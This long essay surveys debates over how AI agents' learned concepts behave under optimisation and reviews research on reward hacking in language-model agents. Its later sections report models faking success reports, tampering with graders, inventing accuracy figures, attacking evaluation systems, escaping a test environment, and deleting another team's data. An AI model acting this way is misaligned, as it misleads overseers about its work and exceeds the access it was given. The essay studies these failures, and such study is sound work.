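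Ege Erdil, who works on forecasting AI, objected in a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez that a single number can't express the difference between two sets of values. If they differ at all, there will be some possible world about which they differ a lot. Fernandez proposed a definition. Let $U$ be one person's utility function, which assigns a number to every possible world, and let $x_U$ be the world that maximises it. The distance to another utility function $U'$ is then

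$$d = U(x_U) - U(x_{U'}),$$

which is what the first person loses if the second gets to arrange the universe. By this measure, both men expected $d$ to be very large even between the two of them. They presumably agree about most ordinary situations, so two sets of values can be close together on ordinary cases and far apart at their maxima.

### Drawing a face and searching for one

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Grace's comparison with "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that networks can learn what a face is, but the most face-like thing they can produce is not much like a human face.

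The website's portraits come from a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture. The discriminator tries to tell these pictures from real photographs, and the generator learns to make that harder. Once training is over, the website needs only the generator. It draws new random numbers for each portrait and displays the result,

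$$x = G(z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

so the faces it shows are roughly as varied as those in the photographs. At no point does it compare many pictures to find the one with the highest score.

Soares had a different operation in mind. Take a network that assigns a score $s(x)$ to any picture $x$ for how much it resembles a face, and look for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x s(x).$$

One way to search is to start from random static, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, change all the pixels in the direction that raises the score, and repeat many times. The search can arrive at any arrangement of pixels, including many that no camera would record.

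People have run such searches on classifiers of everyday objects, and the Dalmatian that does not look like a dog is a typical result. Google's DeepDream, a 2015 program that exaggerates whatever a classifier detects in a picture, is famous for images full of eyes and dogs' snouts. Other searches end in images that look like static to a person, although the classifier is almost certain of its label. A likely reason is that the classifier only had to tell real photographs apart. Spotted fur is good evidence for a Dalmatian, and no training picture was covered in spotted fur without containing a dog, so adding more fur could keep raising the score.

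These images are good evidence that a network can classify photographs well and still give its highest score to a very strange picture. The evidence about faces is indirect. One reader of Grace's essay predicted that the picture a face discriminator rates highest would be at least as weird as the DeepDream images, but admitted they had not tried it. The reader also expected the generator to start making inhuman faces if it kept training after the discriminator stopped. If so, the portraits look normal partly because the discriminator kept learning from the generator's latest mistakes. An agent that keeps learning from a fixed critic would not have that protection.

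### The most probable face and the highest-scoring face

A reader who posts as cfoster0 thought Soares's demand was confused. To a machine-learning researcher, the most face-like picture would naturally mean the one to which the generator assigns the highest probability. The density of the random numbers $z$ is highest when they are all zero, so cfoster0 set them to zero in a generator called StyleGAN2-ADA and got a normal face.

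Strictly, this is the peak among lists of random numbers, which need not be the peak among pictures. A generator squeezes some regions of $z$ together and stretches others. If it is invertible, the density of a picture is

$$p(x) = \frac{p(z)}{\left|\det \partial G/\partial z\right|},$$

so a picture from a squeezed region can be more probable than the one at zero. The reader who raised this point still expected the most probable picture to be an ordinary face.

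Another reader defended Soares, arguing that someone who wants to write a really good essay needs to find an exceptionally good one, not the most probable one. An agent that acts on its values is in the same position, so what matters is how its concept behaves on the options that score highest. The reader added that the most probable essay under a language model is a single word or, after a correction for length, the same word repeated. So even a good model of ordinary essays can give its highest probability to an absurd one, although essays drawn from it at random may read well.

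Does a planner have to look for a maximum? It could also draw its plans from a generator that has learned what ordinary plans look like, and use its concept of a good outcome to steer the draw. Some image generators already work like this. Roughly speaking, they draw a picture $x$ with probability proportional to

$$p(x)\,e^{k s(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is how probable the picture is without steering, $s(x)$ is the classifier's score, and the number $k$ sets how strongly the score counts. Suppose that ordinary faces all score 0, and that freakish pictures score 10 but have a total probability of only one in a trillion. With $k=1$, the system draws a freakish picture about once in 45 million attempts. With $k=2$ it does so about once in 2,000 attempts, and with $k=3$ more than 90% of the time. The generator and the classifier are the same in all three cases.

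Both sides of the faces dispute can therefore be right about the same networks. A reader who supported Grace's comparison thought that planners of this type could work well, but noted that increasing the weight on the score makes their plans higher-scoring and less realistic. The reader who had defended Soares replied that a low weight has a drawback too, because it limits the planner to things people have already done. That reader also thought most good futures would look strange today.

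Fernandez pointed out another difference between faces and values. People can recognise a face almost perfectly, so a picture that looks like a face to everyone is a success. But a plan can look good to everyone and still be bad. For example, a plan to guard a diamond can seem to have worked when a thief has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake. Training an AI on people's verdicts can teach it their mistakes, and people would not notice this by looking at the results.

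Erdil's main objection was that rare errors matter more when the decisions are important. If a face generator fails once in a million pictures, someone sees green goo, and the engineers can use the picture to improve the network. An AI that makes a million important decisions a day with the same error rate will make about one bad decision a day, and a single one could be catastrophic. Good average performance can't rule this out. Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace was, but he said her arguments alone would have left him pretty worried.

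### Choosing by a concept without maximising it

Alex Turner rejects the comparison's underlying assumption that an agent with a concept of something good will want to activate that concept as strongly as possible. He says he has a concept of an awesome relationship but is not looking for the relationship that would activate it most. If he somehow came to consider such a relationship, he would be strongly drawn to it. But he decides what to think about next based on what he wants, and he wants a partner, so he has no reason to search for whatever would most activate the concept.

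On Turner's account, valuing something means having many influences on one's decisions, which act in different situations. Valuing sweets might consist of thousands of small rules, such as reaching for sweets when they are in view, planning to get some when hungry, and salivating on hearing the word. If one of these rules disappears, the person still values sweets, so an agent can get by with concepts that are far from perfect. The rules also need not contain any overall number, and without one it makes no sense to talk of maximising the value. An experimenter could look for the input that makes the relevant neurons fire fastest, but this would not get the person more sweets.

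The CoinRun agent is a small example of this, since it ran straight past the spot its own critic rated highest. But its actor did not use the critic to choose actions, so the example provides little evidence about agents that compare plans by a learned score.

Turner agrees that such agents can suffer badly from the optimiser's curse. An agent that scored every possible plan and chose the highest-scoring one would fool itself, but he considers that agent a poor idealisation of real ones, which think of only a few plans. For example, when choosing among three research projects, he might reject the best one because he was in a bad mood when he thought about it, but he wouldn't expect the mistake to be fatal.

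Turner also expects an agent that can think about its own thinking to guard against such errors. An agent that wants to make diamonds could search for new plans by simulating hostile superintelligences, but one of them might persuade it that a worthless plan would produce an enormous number of diamonds. The agent can predict that this search would lead to few real diamonds, so it works on its manufacturing methods instead. The boy in Turner's story who wants his mother's good opinion has no such reason to avoid plans that fool his model of her.

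### Where the few plans come from

Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, replied that considering few plans does not in itself make an agent safer. When an intelligent agent considers two or three candidates, some process has already picked them out of a vast number of worse ones. If each of three candidates is as good, by the agent's own standard, as the best of 10,000 random plans, then the agent has in effect searched 30,000 plans while appearing to choose among three. Whether this is dangerous depends on how the agent came up with the three.

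In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a world model was far too optimistic about plans from a long gradient search, but much less so about the same number of plans from a network that had learned from recorded behaviour. The difference came from how the plans were produced, as one would expect from Shah's reply. But the result also supports Turner, who expects an agent to get its ideas from something more like the trained network than the gradient search. However, the errors were in predicting a robot's movements, and a network that learned from behaviour aimed at a mistaken goal might well propose plans that share the mistake.

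Turner wrote a rough program for the kind of agent he means. It starts with an empty plan, and a learned model generates five possible changes. The program accepts the first change that increases the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats this until none of the changes helps. Shah was surprised, because this looked to him like an ordinary program for maximising a score. Turner answered that the learned model makes the difference. A model rewarded in the past for making diamonds will produce better ways of making diamonds, whereas one rewarded for impressing a grader will produce plans to study the grader. He acknowledged that he had no satisfactory definition separating the two kinds of agent. Shah said that without one he couldn't tell which step of Turner's argument he disagreed with.

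Shah also worried that training might attach an agent's values to the wrong thing. The designers might once mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward the plan that produced them. Or they might reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which led to diamonds at the time, and much later the agent covers the universe in clear quartz. Turner is right that losing one small rule leaves a value mostly intact. In Shah's examples, though, training has added an influence toward something other than diamonds, and the agent uses all its planning ability to pursue it.

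Steven Byrnes made a related objection to the idea that a thoughtful agent will avoid inputs that deceive it. The agent itself has to decide which inputs are deceptive. Suppose its concept of a diamond differs from the programmer's, and it finds an easy way to make something that only it would call a diamond. The agent would have no reason to avoid what the programmer considers an exploit, because it would see only a clever new method. Byrnes thought Turner's description left out this conflict only because it left out the programmer. After the two talked, Turner blamed his own unclear writing for the apparent disagreement, since he had meant to criticise only grader-optimisers.

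An agent can also drift to the edge of its concept without aiming for it. Shah imagines that the diamond maker finds a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities. Across fleets of factories, even a 0.001% improvement is worth a great deal, so the agent has to work out how impure a diamond can be before it stops being one. Turner answers that an agent that wants diamonds will try to get this right, while a grader-optimiser would try to get it wrong. The two do differ in how much effort they put into finding mistakes. But as long as allowing impurities saves energy, plans that use less energy will tend to lie near the boundary, where a small error in the concept can decide the outcome.

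### Attaching value to a concept

Byrnes has also described how engineers might use one of an agent's own concepts to give it a goal. He calls the plan the least bad one he knows and doesn't claim it would work. It applies to agents that learn somewhat as the human brain does, with one part that produces thoughts and another that assigns each thought a value.

He introduces it with a story about the moon. Imagine that the person you admire most tells you that the moon is awesome, at an age when this makes a deep impression. You would start to like everything connected with it. You might collect moon-themed cards or apply to become an astronaut, and you would hate the idea of a supervillain blowing up the moon. In Byrnes's simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted combination of the values of its parts,

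$$v(\text{thought}) = \sum_i a_i\, v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the value of concept $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the thought involves it. Raising the value of a single concept, the moon, therefore changes the appeal of every plan that has something to do with it.

For an AI, the concept would be human flourishing. An agent that has learned from a lot of human language will have this concept, because it needs it to understand the phrase. The engineers would find the pattern of network activity that represents the concept, perhaps by recording which artificial neurons respond when people in videos say the words. They would check that the pattern stands for flourishing and not for somebody talking about it. They would then set the pattern's value very high and let the agent's other values fade. Useful habits, such as the agent recharging its batteries, would regain some value through learning because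 they contribute to flourishing.

Byrnes thinks such an agent would not edit itself to believe that everyone is flourishing, because it would have to judge the plan to do so beforehand, by its present values. It would foresee a world in which it believes that people flourish although they don't, and it doesn't want that world. Similarly, someone who loves the moon and hears about the supervillain would not tape a white paper circle to the ceiling and arrange to believe that it was the moon.

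The weighted sum can't explain this by itself, because the thought of blowing up the moon also involves the moon and would get a high value. Byrnes suggests that the thought has two steps, with the moon present and then absent, and that the brain responds to the change, though he is unsure of the details. The protection against self-deception depends on something like this, since the thought of falsely believing that people flourish also involves flourishing. The agent has to distinguish a world where people flourish from one where it only believes they do, because the concept of flourishing is active in its mind when it thinks of either.

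### When a concept comes apart

Even an agent that makes this distinction has to decide what counts as flourishing. Byrnes describes the concept as a loose bundle of associations. In familiar circumstances these mostly occur together, so it hardly matters how much weight the agent gives each one. As the agent learns more and considers stranger plans, some may occur without the others, and it will have to extend the concept to cases that the old examples don't cover. The researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this problem concept extrapolation. Byrnes says his plan gives the designers no control over how the agent extends the concept.

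Suppose that the agent's concept of flourishing has four parts (good health, happy feelings, close friends and freedom to choose), and that an ordinary good life scores 1 on each, for a total of 4. The agent considers giving everyone a drug and a devoted artificial companion. It predicts scores of 1 for health, 3 for happy feelings, 1 for friends and 0 for freedom, for a total of 5. This prediction may be accurate. The agent wants the real outcome and isn't trying to deceive itself, but it prefers this future to one full of ordinary good lives. Judging plans by its present values prevents the agent from falsely believing that people are flourishing only to the extent that those values account for what is missing.

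Byrnes also discusses a less sinister case, in which people change themselves so much that they no longer match the agent's concept of a human. The agent might try to stop them, even if the change would make them better off. He agrees this could happen and has no answer to it.

One reader objected that people fall for substitutes all the time. Some bodybuilders inject their muscles with oil, which makes them bigger but no stronger, and the result often does not even look like muscle. People who value peace and harmony in a group may avoid every quarrel, including those the group needs to have before it can be at peace. Someone who wants to protect the moon but has only ever known it as a white disc will guard a white disc, even one made of paper. Judged by their present values, this person is better off not learning that the moon is a distant rock, because a rock in space is much harder to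 protect than a piece of paper.

Byrnes replied that these examples combine several distinct failures. The engineers might attach value to the wrong concept, the agent's short-term wishes might override its long-term ones, or the agent might pursue the right thing without knowing the facts. He accepted that all of these could happen to his AI, but disagreed that the bodybuilder must be making a mistake, since some people may just want enormous arms. He also thought it obvious that people can value things they can't perceive, such as the moon when it is out of sight.

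The objection holds only for someone who can tell the paper from the moon. They won't accept the paper as a replacement, but someone who can't tell the two apart might. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent may not have been able to tell the keys in the maze from those displayed in its inventory, which it sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach.

People often learn from such mistakes because their bodies correct them. A child who loves sweets eats too many, feels sick and likes them less afterwards. Byrnes deliberately left this kind of correction out of his plan, apart from the single edit that gives flourishing its high value. Without it, an agent with good goals would be less likely to lose them, but an agent whose concept of flourishing was slightly wrong would also keep that concept and would probably resist anyone who tried to change it.

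### The same robot with different minds

Suppose the household robot has come to value clear floors and bare surfaces. The tidy rooms in its training also contained the family's belongings, but it never learned that these should stay. By its concept of tidiness, a room with the toys put away in their box scores 1, while a room with everything taken to the dump would score 1.1, so the best possible living room is an empty one. Whether the robot would empty the room depends on three things about which the two sides make different assumptions.

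The robot first has to think of the plan. Grace imagines a machine that tidies a house with a huge number of reflexes, each linking a situation to a movement. This machine doesn't search for ways to make rooms tidier, so we wouldn't expect it to find a strange new one. Turner has in mind a planner that learned its ideas from earlier tidying. It would mostly think of boxes and shelves, so it probably wouldn't find one either. Shah would ask what else the robot has learned to suggest. If it once earned a reward after the family gave some toys away, it may already have the idea of "fewer toys", which is close to the idea of no toys at all.

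How hard the robot searches also matters. Suppose that one suggestion in a million is to empty the room, and that the robot makes 100 decisions a day. If it considers five suggestions per decision, it will think of the plan about once every 2,000 days, or five and a half years. If it considers 5,000, it will think of it about every two days. Soares and the readers who defended him are concerned with agents that search about that hard or far harder, because they expect the most capable agents to do so. Turner expects capable agents to direct their search at things they want, so that more thinking leads mainly to better ways of putting toys away. Either could be right, depending on the robot's history, and we can't tell which from pictures of faces.

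Once it has thought of the plan, the robot may or may not doubt its own concept. Suppose it gives a probability $p$ to the possibility that tidying means putting things where people can find them, in which case an empty room is worth −5 and a full toy box is still worth 1. Emptying the room then has an expected value of

$$1.1(1-p) - 5p = 1.1 - 6.1p,$$

which is greater than 1 only if $p$ is below about 0.016. A doubt of 2% is enough to save the furniture, and a robot this unsure would also have a reason to ask the family before doing anything so drastic.

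Turner's reflective agent is meant to have some caution of this kind, but Shah points out that something has to produce that caution. If the robot judges everything by a single concept, it has no way to tell that the concept is mistaken. If another process in the robot reviews its concepts, an agent that aims for a grader's score could have such a process too. The robot must also doubt the right thing. A robot that is unsure whether shelves count as surfaces, but has never considered that people might want to keep their belongings, will still call the removal van to take them away.

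## Loophole exploitation in language-model agents

Researchers have been collecting real cases of specification gaming for years. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind keeps the best-known list. In one entry, a graduate student used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the programs that win most often, to produce a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on a board without edges. The winning program requested moves so far away that the opposing programs crashed, so it won by default. In another entry, an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game stopped racing and circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same few targets for points. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers, including an agent that feigned success in a video game by seeking out drug-induced hallucinations within it.

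Such cases show that designers overlook loopholes and that optimisation can reach them, but they show much less about what the program was aiming for. The evolutionary algorithm would have kept the tic-tac-toe player whether or not anything in the program represented the opponent's memory.

Collections like these also can't show how often exploitation happens. Dharna and colleagues picked their 26 cases for being surprising, and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd occurred, so the cases could have come from a thousand runs or a million. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, likewise describes reports of leading language models exploiting their tests as examples from particular tasks, "not prevalence estimates".

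Language models can read instructions and answer questions about what they did, which makes it easier to tell whether they looked for a loophole or ended up using one without looking for it. It helps to know whether anyone suggested the exploit, whether the model recognised that it was failing the task, and whether it stopped once it was told what people wanted. If a model uses an exploit that nobody suggested and that it recognises as forbidden, that is much stronger evidence that it was looking for a loophole than a high score alone.

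### Training on flawed rewards

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, describes four "vulnerability games" with flaws that a language model could discover during reinforcement learning. Nobody told the models to exploit them. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* explains the games one by one:

- The model answers a question and reports whether its answer is correct, and an occasional audit checks the report. Models learned to claim success regardless.
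- The model writes a summary and earns reward for using the same word sequences as a reference text. Models learned to copy text that scored well but was less useful.
- The model submits computer code in a structured file that also contains a field for the score. Models learned to change the score.
- The model receives harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. Models learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test, and less safely otherwise.

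The self-grading game shows that a model needs little understanding to learn such an exploit. Suppose the model receives a reward of 1 for claiming success and 0 for admitting failure, but an audit catches one false claim in ten, and the reward for that claim is $-2$ instead. A false claim then earns $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.7$ on average, which is more than the reward for admitting failure. Training will therefore strengthen the habit of claiming success whether or not the model can tell which of its answers are wrong.

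According to IBM Research, models found the exploits in the self-grading and writing-style games by chance, earned reward and then used them more. Copying in the summary game earned extra reward from the start. The exposure of each exploit, in the sense of Lyu and colleagues, probably affected how quickly it spread. Performance on the intended task sometimes held steady or improved, and in those cases developers who watched only that measure would have missed the problem.

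An agent that had learned to seek high scores would be expected to look for loopholes in new games too. IBM Research describes the exploits as general skills that carry over broadly to new tasks, but according to the paper's abstract, they transfer in "structured but limited ways". Limited transfer is more consistent with agents learning particular habits than with their learning to search for loopholes in general. Student models also picked up the exploits by imitating a cheating teacher, but several exploits lasted longer in models that had learned them by reinforcement.

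*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* measures how training drives an agent's visible reward away from the intended result. It uses text versions of small grid games, each with a visible reward for the agent and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. One game, Boat Race, is a simplified version of the lagoon case. The agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction on a circular track, while the hidden score measures progress around the track. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, they did badly on both measures. After training, the two largest earned about 22 points of visible reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow, and their hidden score was close to 0.

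The exploit earned no more reward than honest racing, so it is not clear evidence of a preference for cheating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training on the game and earned 24 points of visible reward and 48 points of hidden score. A planner that compared the two strategies would have had no reason to choose the exploit. The trained models never tried a full lap, so training could not reinforce one, and they ended up with a gap between visible reward and hidden score without seeking it.

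In another of these games, smaller models learned to walk into the water and drown. Drowning ends the episode, which loses them fewer points than wandering around without finding the goal. The models had settled on the best of the bad options they had tried. They had not exploited a gap between the reward and the intended result, because both were poor.

### Loopholes in laws and contracts

A grid game has few possible plans, but a set of regulations can have loopholes that take experts years to notice. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 are based on real regulations that authorities later amended to close a loophole, with the amendments left out. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move the same loopholes to invented worlds.

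In each system, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B read the rules and the scoring scheme and wrote a plan in ordinary language. A second language model worked out which actions the plan involved, simulated their results and gave a score. Plans received a higher reward if they ranked high within their group, and a further half point if they beat the best score so far. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it to the next prompt.

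Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but its plans matched 61.25% of the real amendments. In the system for airline tickets, a traveller earned one point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The model suggested "hidden-city" ticketing, booking a cheaper flight that continues past the real destination and getting off at the stopover. It also advised taking only hand luggage and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off the booking. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments in that system.

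Reinforcement learning contributed less to these results than the 61.25% suggests. The table shows the share of known loopholes that each method found with the same number of attempts.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling plans from the untrained model | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompting it repeatedly with the growing list of closed loopholes | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
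| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The untrained model already found most of the loopholes that training uncovered in the real regulations, and it did better than the trained model in the invented worlds. It had probably read about many of the real loopholes, including hidden-city tickets, because the researchers took them from news reports, forums and policy documents. The same explanation may apply to the result on drug patents, where the model first found a loophole that the United States closed by law in 2003, then one that a court restricted in 2013, and then others that Congress has only debated.

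Plans that matched no known amendment made up 12.8% of the distinct plans for real regulations, 34.2% for planted loopholes and 32.6% for invented worlds. These are candidates for new loopholes, but a plan can also fail to match an amendment because it would not work. On a scale from 1 to 4, a language-model judge gave the trained model's plans an average feasibility of 2.8 for real regulations but 1.9 for invented worlds.

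The prompt asked for a high score under the rules, so using a loophole was close to what the user had requested. The legislators' intentions were not part of the task. When the researchers later asked the model to criticise the plans that training had produced, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It also could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was exploiting the rules rather than the simulator's quirks. It also suggests that the model relied more on trial and error and its general knowledge than on predicting the simulator's scores.

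Closing loopholes one at a time did not end the exploitation. When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five systems, scores levelled off early but the list of loopholes kept growing. Many later plans kept the old exploit and changed the wording to comply with the new rule. Penalties up to 20 times as severe delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

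### When models know what is wanted

A model can break people's rules unintentionally if it hasn't been told what they want. In the grid games, the prompts described the grid, the agent and the available moves but not the goal. With these prompts, the untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9 in Boat Race. When the prompt told it to complete laps, its hidden score rose to 22. The study emphasises that this is still well below the 48 that the Thinking model achieved without being given a goal, and concludes that unclear instructions were not the main cause. But the added instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models. Without that instruction, the Instruct model's visible score was −20, so it had not been exploiting the reward.

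In another game, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present. All four leading models in the study preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A model exploiting the supervisor's absence would have taken the shortcut only when unwatched, so these models were probably just taking the shortest route.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has stronger evidence that models seek loopholes. It tests how well models can attack computer systems by asking them to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated network. The rules limit which systems and methods they can use. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to break these limits in some runs, although none was prompted to cheat. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked the machines they were running on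 and probed the evaluation software for the answer. When a set-up mistake made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

At least some of these models knew that they were breaking the rules. AISI found cases where a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and many wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning.

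In the clearest of these cases, the model was seeking a gap. Nobody had suggested the exploit, the model knew the rule, and it chose a plan that would produce the flag without showing the skill the test was meant to measure. Simple habit is also a poor explanation for an attack on an unfamiliar evaluation system. But the task was to find the flag, so the model's goal may have been the flag itself, regardless of how it would be evaluated. These cases therefore show seeking, but they don't show that the model is a grader-optimiser.

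Something similar happened outside AISI's tests. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

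### Instructions that change what cheating teaches

Instructions can also affect what a model learns from an exploit that earns reward. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) credits inoculation prompting to Wichers and colleagues and to Tan and colleagues, who both published the method in 2025. Engineers add a sentence to the training prompt that permits or requests the exploit, and they leave it out when people use the model. The aim is for the model to learn to exploit loopholes only when told to.

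This can work partly because policy gradients reinforce an action in the situation where it earned reward, which for a language model includes the prompt. Whether the action also becomes more likely under other prompts depends on how the model generalises. If the prompt already accounts for the cheating, training is less likely to change how the model behaves without that prompt.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested the method with arithmetic puzzles. Models had to write an expression that passed a check, but they could also tamper with the file that contained the check. During training, the prompt included a hint that made the loophole attractive. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, exploited the loophole in nearly 100% of attempts. When the researchers removed the hint for testing, the cheating almost disappeared.

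The file was still open to tampering, so an agent that had learned to get a passing result by any means would have kept tampering with it. These models had instead learned to respond to a hint. The result is consistent with the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, in which training on the same honest solutions led to more or less cheating depending on whether the prompt kept its original instruction. A drawback of the method is that a model that exploits the check almost every time gets very little practice at solving the puzzles.

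Developers are interested in inoculation because learning to cheat can affect a model's behaviour in other situations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. After a model in that study learned to exploit its programming tasks in training, it pretended in some evaluations to share its trainers' goals and did something like sabotage. Certain changes to training reduced these effects. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from narrow training emergent misalignment.

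*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compares ways of preventing emergent misalignment. Two of its training prompts warn that some tasks may have flawed tests and describe known exploits, such as ending a program before the tests can run. One then permits cheating. The other asks the model to cheat whenever it can, because this will help the developers find flaws, and says that cheating counts as helpful behaviour. The study also tested whether training on synthetic documents would give the same protection, but this did not prevent emergent misalignment. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, documents of this kind had a large effect on what models did to satisfy a grader. A belief may therefore change a model's choices without changing what the model learns from cheating.

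### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

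Cheating rates can differ almost eightfold between models from a single company, so building a capable agent does not inevitably produce one that cheats often. AISI also found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating, and suggests that the details of training matter more. But IBM Research reports that exploits became more common in its games as models became more capable. The two findings need not conflict, because AISI compared finished models from different developers, who may have trained them to avoid cheating to different degrees.

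Gray Swan's rates measure a broad category of misbehaviour that includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent may have known about the other team and ignored it, or it may have been careless. A cheating rate alone does not show which explanation is right, and it also depends on how much temptation the scenarios contain. The US standards agency NIST similarly warns that its own counts of cheating are detections by its current tool, not absolute claims about any model.

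Thaman's benchmark makes it easier to see what the agents were doing. It tested 13 somewhat older models on multi-step jobs such as searching logs, repairing data and speeding up programs. The prompts did not mention cheating or monitoring, and every task had an honest solution. The environments resembled common public tests, where agents can often read the files used for grading.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It found a folder of grading data and copied the answers from it in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. It read the program that would check its work, found that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

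The o3 and R1-Zero cases provide different evidence. o3 had no indication that the folder was off limits, and its answers were correct, so it may have thought it had found a sensible shortcut. R1-Zero had just invented its results, so it must have known that it had not trained anything. It also predicted how the check would respond and chose its plan accordingly, so it was using foresight to seek a gap. Across the models that showed their reasoning, 72% of the episodes with exploits included an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was efficient or practical.

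The agents exploited loopholes more on harder versions of the same tasks. These versions had the same loopholes, but completing the tasks without using one took a median of 23 steps instead of 12.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
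| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

For any single model with an exploit rate near zero, the increase on harder tasks could be chance, but none of the 13 models exploited less on those tasks. Better-protected environments lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that agents completed correctly hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Many of the exploits had apparently saved effort on tasks the agents could do honestly. Once the shortcuts were gone, the agents mostly did the work instead of finding new loopholes, although a more capable agent might have found some.

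DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are the most informative pair because they share an architecture and pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. V3 then learned mainly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement. V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks.

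Thaman acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. The two models differ in all their training after pretraining, and V3's examples may have taught it to respect unstated rules. Among other developers' models, those that rely more on reinforcement learning for their reasoning also have higher exploit rates. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also included reinforcement learning, had no exploits on the standard tasks. Reinforcement learning seems to make cheating more likely unless other parts of training counteract it.

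### Do language models tell us about planners?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes argues that the fairly good behaviour of today's language models is no reason to expect the same from the agents that worry him most, which learn by reinforcement and planning. Those agents have goals and search for actions that achieve them, but an AI could also do something impressive by copying skilled people. He thinks the first method produces ruthless behaviour unless designers find a way to prevent it, while the second produces behaviour roughly as decent as that of the people it copies. Today's language models, in his view, rely mostly on copying.

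Byrnes argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that language models get most of their ability from imitation. Reinforcement may use a large share of the computation, but each attempt at a task conveys very little information because the model learns only how well it did, whereas text conveys information with every word. Models also still reason in readable language, and Byrnes expects reinforcement to erode that readability because the reward usually doesn't depend on it. In some older experiments, models without reinforcement, given up to a thousand tries, could solve most of the problems that models with reinforcement could.

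Byrnes illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Suppose a random program would do some task once in $10^{100}$ attempts, imitation raises the success rate to 0.1%, and reinforcement then raises it to 90%. Measured in bits, or doublings of the probability, the two contributions are

$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{10^{-3}} \approx 10.$$

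By this measure, imitation did nearly all the work, although reinforcement made the difference between an unreliable tool and a useful one.

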